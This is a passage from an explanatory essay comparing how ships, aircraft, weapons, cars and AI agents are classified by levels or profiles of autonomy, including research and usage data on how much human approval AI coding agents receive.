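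IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains the adopted text. A mode describes whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether there are people on board. It belongs to a function during one phase of a voyage, so a ship can have several modes at once and change them on the way. Each ship's safety certificate comes with a record that sets them out in a table. For an imaginary cargo ship with a crew on board, part of the table might look like this:

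| Voyage phase | Function | Mode | Who performs it, and where | Who supervises it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Navigation | Autonomous | Software on the ship | Remote operator on shore |
| Open sea | Machinery | Autonomous | Software on the ship | Engineer on board |
| Port approach | Navigation | Remote | Remote operator on shore | Master on board |

This is close to an autonomy profile. The code also defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. These are almost exactly the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. IACS had suggested in 2021 that any definition of autonomy at sea should start from how people and devices share these stages. Researchers have had trouble using the stages to predict human performance, but the IMO uses them only to describe who does what.

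The code defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", a remnant of the old scale. It also still has to specify which ships it covers, and more automation alone doesn't bring a cargo ship under it. The ship must have autonomous or remote technology that assists or replaces the crew in controlling its functions, and the country responsible for the ship must decide that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient. Two countries could decide differently about identical ships, so a shipowner can predict the outcome less easily than a carmaker reading California's permit rules.

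Approval also takes a lot of work. The owner has to submit a description of the planned operation, a risk assessment, a summary of who does which tasks in normal and emergency conditions, and a testing plan, and has to revise them if the operation changes. An authority that reviews a few expensive ships a year probably has time to study all this, but an officer at the roadside would not.

The code also doesn't solve the problem of human supervision. Crew and remote operators must "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software, which is hard for someone on shore who has watched it work perfectly for weeks. The IMO does recognise that an operator's attention is limited. If a centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind the approval. Any degree of autonomy assigned to the first ship would stay the same, although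 the operator's work might double.

The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but it is voluntary, and its practical results are still unknown. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the committee expected to set up a group in December 2026 to plan an experience-gathering period, and to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that would apply from January 2032. In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, a commentary for the trade body Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh (2026) welcomes the move away from degrees because they make autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is. But Shahbakhsh also expects the new language to need refining, and says the experience-gathering period should be used to test whether the code is clear and practical enough.

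Some people in shipping still use the degrees. West P&I used them to explain autonomous ships in May 2026, the month the IMO adopted the code. Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* described the same range, from automation with a crew on board to ships that decide independently, but left out the numbers. Four short descriptions are easier to remember than a certificate with a table for every phase of the voyage, and they may be enough for someone who only wants a rough idea of what an autonomous ship is.

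### Airlines let pilots combine features

In 2013, a working group on flight-deck automation that included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that several airlines had started with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After training pilots and flying under these policies, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. Jamieson and Skraaning quote the group's explanation that pilots can select the parts of an automatic flight system independently and in different combinations.

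The parts of an aircraft's automation include an autopilot, which moves the controls, and an autothrottle, which adjusts the engines' thrust. A flight director displays guidance for the pilot to follow, and a flight management system works out the route. A pilot may steer by hand while the autothrottle holds the speed, or let the autopilot steer while setting the thrust by hand, and neither arrangement is clearly the higher level.

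The difficulty grows quickly with the number of parts. If each of these four could be on or off independently, there would be 16 combinations. A scale that started with everything off and added one part at a time would have five levels and leave out the other 11 combinations. Ranking one combination above another only when it includes everything that is on in the other would leave 55 of the 120 possible pairs unranked.

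The airlines replaced the levels with a policy that lets pilots choose whatever combination of features suits the situation. This gives pilots more freedom but less guidance. Under the old policy, a captain could tell a first officer to go down one level, and both would know what to switch off if they had learned the same list. Under the new policy, the captain has to name the features to switch off.

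Later US guidance is organised similarly. The FAA's 2022 advisory circular on managing an aircraft's flight path treats flying by hand, managing automated systems, monitoring, and controlling the aircraft's energy as skills that pilots need to combine. It covers them as training topics and does not arrange them on a scale of levels.

The change of policy is good evidence that ranked levels were awkward in daily use, because these airlines had tried them and had no obvious reason to give up a convenient tool. It is not evidence that flying became safer, which would require comparing pilots' errors before and after the change, or between airlines with different policies. Dropping the scale also had little legal effect for airlines, because the captain is responsible for the flight whichever features are on. In Britain, by contrast, switching on a car's authorised self-driving feature changes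 who can be prosecuted.

### The Pentagon asks who selects the target

The US Department of Defense needed a boundary for weapons because it wanted senior officials to look at some of them before anyone built or used them. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board advised against levels, and the department revised it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by what an operator does after activating them:

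- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it.
- Other autonomous weapons select and engage targets without an operator having to supervise them in this way.

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time.

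On the 1978 scale, a semi-autonomous weapon that waits for approval is similar to Level 5, and a weapon that fires unless an operator stops it is similar to Level 6. But the directive uses these categories only to decide which weapons need review and doesn't present them as stages of development. It also requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never numbered these levels, so an official has to decide what is appropriate for each weapon and its use.

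The boundary is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as selecting a target. For example, a homing missile fired at one ship may hit another nearby after its seeker switches on near the end of its flight. The directive counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if operators follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they chose. The category therefore depends on how people use the missile as well as on its design.

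The categories take no account of a crew's training, which the directive requires separately. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in automatic mode and would count as operator-supervised because its crew could have stopped it, even though the Army had failed to train them properly. A new weapon that worked the same way and defended a crewed base could qualify for the exception from senior review.

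Outsiders have little evidence of how well the directive works because the department does not routinely publish its reviews. The categories have lasted more than a decade, through a major revision, without becoming a numbered scale.

### Koopman's driving modes

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, wants to replace the levels in public discussion with categories based on what a car asks of the person in it. PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, a notice of the proposal from an organization that educates the public about automated vehicles, blames much of the confusion about SAE's levels on their engineering point of view. Koopman proposed four modes, which correspond only roughly to the levels:

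| Mode | What the person has to do | Closest SAE levels |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drive, with some help from the car | 0 and 1 |
| Supervised | Keep their eyes on the road while the car steers and controls its speed | 2 |
| Automated | Nothing while the car drives, but they may have to take over later | 3 and some of 4 |
| Autonomous | Nothing, because the car needs no human driver | The rest of 4, and 5 |

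The most useful difference is in the treatment of Level 4. A private car that drives itself on motorways and a robotaxi with no driver's seat can both be Level 4, but the person in the private car may have to drive when the motorway ends. Koopman puts the two in different modes, just as British law separates user-in-charge features from no-user-in-charge ones. A Level 3 car and a Level 4 car can also share a mode if the person has the same responsibilities in both.

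The modes still have an order, from the person doing everything to the person doing nothing, so carmakers could advertise them as stages of progress. The names may also confuse people, because many use "automated" and "autonomous" as synonyms. When Seppelt and colleagues tested plainer names for types of automation, some improved drivers' understanding and others made it worse. Koopman's approach is promising because it starts with what a driver needs to know, but researchers should test these names on drivers before anyone puts them in a law.

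### One motorway car in three schemes

Suppose a car can drive itself on motorways at up to 110 km/h, except in snow. The person in the driver's seat may look away. Before the car reaches its exit, it flashes a light, sounds an alarm and shakes the seat, and gives the person 10 seconds to take over. If nobody responds, it stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights.

SAE would probably class this feature as Level 3, because it relies on a person to take over and its emergency stop is outside the scope of the levels. If its designers had made it able to reach a low-risk state by itself every time, it would be Level 4, even if it still asked the driver first. In Britain it would be a user-in-charge feature if the government had authorised it. Without authorisation, the person would legally still be driving, although the software and its SAE level would be the same. An autonomy profile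 would list the car's speed limit, weather limits, takeover time, emergency stop and division of tasks separately, without giving an overall category.

| | SAE Level 3 | British user-in-charge feature | Autonomy profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | You don't have to supervise, but must be ready to take over and notice obvious failures | You may stop watching the road, you must stay fit to drive, and you are not guilty of an offence if the car speeds | Exactly what the car will do and when, if you read all of it |
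| Insurer | A person is part of the safety plan | You pay a victim directly if the car causes a crash while driving itself, without anyone having to prove fault | Details that could help you set a price, such as top speed and takeover time |
| Inspector | What the manufacturer intended | The car must be safe and legal without monitoring, in the places the authorisation names | A list of features to test, but no pass mark |

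The British category is the most useful for the driver because it establishes what they may do. Under the Law Commissions' scheme, a person takes on a driver's responsibility only when the 10 seconds allowed for a takeover are over. At 110 km/h the car covers about 306 metres in that time, and the person is not to blame if it breaks a lower speed limit on that stretch. Someone who sleeps through the alarm would then count as the driver of a car that is stopping in its lane. Level 3 alone doesn't determine any of this, because SAE's document assigns driving tasks and leaves liability to the law.

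The profile is better for comparing two cars. A feature that gives 10 seconds' warning and one that gives a minute can both be Level 3 and user-in-charge features. The longer warning makes it much easier for a driver to put down a book and look around, which could matter a great deal for safety. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart cite a research review that found some support for 10 seconds but no single accepted takeover time. An insurer would want to know which feature it was covering, and an inspector would have to test the two differently.

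All three schemes depend on records when something goes wrong. After a crash, the police need to know whether the feature was on, and the insurer needs to know whether this was the car involved. When the Commissions reported, the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping required a car to record the time whenever its system switched on or off or asked the driver to take over, but not the location. The Commissions wanted cars to record the location too, and 67 of the 85 people and organisations that answered this question agreed. Even then, the collision sensors of the time might not detect an impact with something as light as a pedestrian, so if nobody saw the crash, the record might show that the feature was on but not that a crash had happened.

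## The same dispute over AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. An agent with access to a calendar, for example, can move a meeting instead of just explaining how to move it, as a chatbot would. By 2024 several researchers had proposed levels of autonomy for agents, and some later schemes borrow directly from SAE's driving levels.

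Agents are harder to grade than cars. A driving system only drives, but one agent may both summarize reports and book train tickets. Its user can also change a setting mid-task so that the agent no longer asks for permission.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user. Each of their five levels is named after the role that remains for the user:

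- L1, operator: the user plans the work, and the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.
- L2, collaborator: both of them plan and work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
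- L4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
- L5, observer: the user can read a log of what the agent does and can switch it off, but has no other influence.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the computer stay the same at every level. At L1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L3 it asks which studies to explore further. At L4 it picks a format for the report and asks only for confirmation, and at L5 it delivers a finished report. The developer chooses the level, and the agent's capability doesn't determine it, much as a machine's self-sufficiency doesn't determine its self-directedness.

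They also propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it interacts with users, and the outside body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and surroundings, so adding a tool that can change a database could void it. This is stricter than SAE's arrangement, in which the level depends on the manufacturer's intent.

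The weak point is the test, which Feng and colleagues call an "assisted evaluation". The tester first gives the agent no help. If the agent completes enough tasks, it is L5. Otherwise the tester offers approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the pass mark. An agent that completes 85% of the tasks alone and 96% with someone to approve its actions is L5 if the pass mark is 80% and L4 if the pass mark is 95%, with no change to its design. The evaluation therefore partly measures capability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

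### A scale that ends in a warning

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents on five levels by how much the AI model controls what the program does. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it chooses tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, the "fully autonomous agent", it writes new code and runs it.

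Mitchell and colleagues use the scale to argue that nobody should build agents at the highest level. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could cause security breaches that no developer foresaw. They examined 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy all grow as people give up control. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

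Their sources included marketing, industry surveys and news articles, which are enough to explain how an agent might cause harm but not how often it does. The argument is most convincing when a single agent loses its safeguards and nothing else changes. It is less convincing for comparing different agents, because an unsupervised agent doing a trivial task may be safer than a supervised one handling medical records.

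### Profiles and permissions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer an autonomy profile, which they call an "agentic profile". It rates an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, on efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), on the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and on generality, the range of tasks it can do. They adapted the autonomy ratings from the driving levels. Their own examples are these:

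| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, although AlphaGo can't affect anything outside a game of Go. That difference appears in the other three ratings.

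Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, defend levels but use two sets of them. They work at ExxonMobil, where lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers review AI projects, and they think such a mixed group needs a small number of clear categories. They criticize scales modelled on SAE's for combining what a system can do with what people permit it to do. Their capability levels run from C1, for a tool that recognizes patterns, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. Their permission levels are:

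- A1: the agent does a single task when a person calls on it.
- A2: it gives advice, and people act on it.
- A3: it carries out a series of steps under supervision, with human approval, a way to undo each action or some other safeguard.
- A4: it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves individual steps.
- A5: it acts under policies that people set beforehand.

An agent's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent can receive at most A3 permission. This rule allows 15 of the 25 possible combinations and, at least in theory, prevents a company from giving an agent more freedom than it can handle. The company can also lower an agent's permission after an accident without arguing about how capable it is.

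### What people actually let agents do

All of these schemes classify an agent by its design or its permissions. Another approach is to record what happens when people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so tests before release can't fully measure it.

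By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions as small. Both descriptions fit the figures, because the interruption rate almost doubled but experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interrupting. The figures don't show whether users were watching during those turns.

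The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were allowing agents more freedom for reasons besides capability.

These measures also have weaknesses. They cover only one company's products, and Claude itself made many of the classifications. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. A fast agent may also finish in one minute what takes a slow one ten, so a longer turn doesn't necessarily mean more autonomy.

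*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposed in 2025 that autonomy could be measured without watching users, by inspecting the code that runs an agent. An inspector scores the code for the agent's possible impact and for human oversight. This takes fewer resources and is safer than running the agent, but the inspector can learn only that a user can switch off approvals, not whether anyone does.

### One coding agent in five schemes

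Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the mistake. The agent plans the repair, reads and edits files, and runs tests without asking, but it has to ask before using the network, for instance to download software. It isn't allowed to release the repaired program to customers, which the developer does by hand. Halfway through, the developer switches on automatic approval. The agent can now use the network without asking, but it still can't release anything, and the developer can still interrupt it.

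One more measure is useful here. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemical research, keeps levels but adds a rate of mandatory human involvement:

*R* = *N*(gates) / *N*(decisions)

*R* is the number of points where a person has to step in, divided by the total number of consequential decisions. Suppose the repair involves 50 such decisions, 25 in each half. In the first half, the agent has to ask about the network five times, so *R* is 5/25, or 20%. In the second half, only the release needs a person, so *R* is 1/25, or 4%.

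| Scheme | While the agent asks about the network | After automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | L4, approver | Somewhere between L4 and L5 |
| What the model controls | Fourth or top step | The same |
| Agentic profile | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.2 | A.3 or A.4, with the rest unchanged |
| Capability and permission | C4 and A3 | C4 and A4 |
| Rate of human involvement | 20% | 4% |

The second half is hard to place on the scale of user roles. Nobody approves the network requests any more, so the agent isn't clearly at L4. But L5 gives the user only an off switch, and this developer can stop the agent, correct it and let it continue, which Feng and colleagues describe at L3. A certificate would also be awkward because it is based on the maximum level, so it would have to cover the agent with automatic approval on, even for the many people who never use that setting.

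Mitchell and colleagues' scale gives the coding agent two possible ratings even before the setting changes. Their table puts any model that "creates & executes new code" at the top level, which includes a coding agent. Their text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would put this agent one level lower. Automatic approval changes neither rating, because the scale measures what the model controls in the program, not whether a person has to approve.

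In the agentic profile, the autonomy rating depends on whether the release counts as one of the "critical determinations" that a person makes at A.3. For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments that an agent affects only through people, and physical environments. An agent that changes a remote database fits none of these categories, but they rated Claude with tools E.3, so the coding agent gets the same rating.

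The two-part scheme of Zheng and colleagues describes the change best. The agent is as capable as before, but its permission has risen from A3 to A4 because it can now send out a customer's payment details without approval, and nobody can take them back. If the company had authorized only A3, the developer has exceeded that with one click, which gives the company a reason to lock the setting.

### Several levels at once

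A single number describes the coding agent poorly, as it did the Defense Science Board's drone. The agent reads files without asking, needs approval to use the network and can't release anything, so an overall rating of L4 describes only its network use.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar split in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A single average across both kinds of decision hides this split, and it changes with the mix of decisions even when people's share of each kind stays the same. At these rates, people would make 15 of the 50 decisions (30%) in a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 about execution, but 30 of the 50 (60%) in a session with 40 planning decisions and 10 about execution.

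Levels can also change during a task, as they did for the Board's drones. The rate of human involvement over the whole repair is 6/50, or 12%, which doesn't match the rate in either half. A level assigned to a single agent also doesn't describe what many agents do together, since the behaviour of the combined system can't be traced to any one of them.

Defenders of levels could answer by grading each permission separately, or by giving an agent the highest level that any of its actions reaches. Separate grades are accurate but amount to a list of permissions, which the user can read without any numbers. Assigning the highest level is the safer choice for an inspector, but it would put an agent that does one harmless thing unsupervised in the same category as one that does everything unsupervised.

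### More than one dimension

Bradshaw and colleagues' objection to a single scale also applies to AI agents. Of the six pairs of systems in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, only three can be ranked without deciding how much each rating counts. For example, Waymo's car can be ranked against AlphaGo because it is at least as high on every rating. It can't be ranked this way against ChatGPT-3.5, because it is higher on three ratings but lower on generality.

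Profiles don't entirely solve the problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy by combining the size of its effects with the kind of environment where they occur. Complete control of a simulated world and slight influence over the physical world therefore both get E.3. This is the same problem as with the rover and the mower, but within one of the four ratings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting.

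Anthropic's February study has the best evidence that actions with more autonomy can carry less risk. Claude scored nearly a million individual uses of tools from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. The scores are rough, but the difference is large enough that a regulator who looked only at autonomy would inspect the agent sending reminders instead of the one moving chemicals.

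According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorizes it. An email to a customer is just as hard to take back if a person approved it. The paper therefore uses one scale for human control and another for what the agent's tools can do.

Designers of levels choose different dimensions, so the same number can mean different things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records the features of 30 widely used agents, treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to L2 on Feng's scale of user roles. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email and ran commands on a computer, yet rates them only L2 on Mirsky's six-level scale. On that scale, an L3 agent must also recognize when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. So asking for help can raise an agent's level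 on Mirsky's scale and lower it on Feng's.

Researchers disagree about whether fully autonomous AI agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of schemes for grading autonomy, reports that none are in operation. Feng and colleagues had listed two examples at L5 in 2025, including a program that does scientific research. The wording of Mitchell and colleagues' table would make every ordinary coding agent fully autonomous. SAE's levels have faults, but they at least give carmakers and regulators a shared scale.

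### Do the levels point towards removing people?

Some of the schemes clearly present greater autonomy as progress. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes its five levels as "capability evolution", from simple rule-following programs to a fully autonomous agent with good values. Zheng and colleagues describe their capability levels with job titles, from junior operator to plant manager, and give unmanned manufacturing as an example of the highest. They expect most real uses to stay between levels A1 and A3, but a reader could easily take the job titles to mean that agents should advance to the highest level.

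*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) criticizes the "autonomy-first" belief that less human involvement is always better. It does not suggest that numbered levels caused this belief, and companies have a reason to hold it even without such levels, because they can sell agents that save labour.

Levels can also be used to argue against full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues number the levels in order to say where to stop. Feng and colleagues argue that a very capable agent can be useful at any level, and that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. L1, for example, suits someone learning a skill, because the user still does the work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider full autonomy a desirable goal either, unless the agent is contained, limited and reliably aligned with human interests. Mindell used Sheridan's ten levels to make much the same argument.

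The way people use agents partly supports the idea of a progression. Claude Code's users approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience, and Anthropic's staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. But the programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the Claude Code team, while relying increasingly on automated code review, still reviewed critical changes by hand. People are handing over some kinds of work and keeping others, which a single scale from L1 to L5 describes poorly.

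### Official definitions without numbers

Governments have mostly used the word "level" for AI without defining numbered levels. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal definitions, the EU's AI Act refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses similar wording. New Zealand and New South Wales define agents by what they do, such as using tools to perform tasks for someone. Singapore's 2020 framework has a category for systems that no human can override. The coding agent wouldn't fall into that category, even with automatic approval on.

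*Mind The Gap* calls this talk of levels a fallacy. It argues that a chatbot becomes an agent when a programmer puts the model in a loop, in which the model writes an instruction, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. On this view, agents differ from chatbots in kind, and a law that puts both on one spectrum misses that difference.

This is a good argument for a legal boundary between chatbots and agents, but agents can still differ in how autonomous they are. *Mind The Gap* defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step before the software acts. An agent that needs confirmation to access the network but not to access files has some of these steps but not others, and automatic approval removes one more.

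Companies still want numbered levels for their own use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at higher levels. It cites SAE's scale as evidence that levels can support regulation and industry practice. But Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that needs only a quick click from its user may be about as dangerous as an L5 agent. A company that follows the method would therefore also have to check what its approvers do.

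Anthropic warns governments against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Feng and colleagues also worry that bored users will approve requests without reading them. A narrower rule could require a person to confirm only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the rule would interrupt an agent about once every 125 actions. Legislators could write such a rule without assigning the agent a level.
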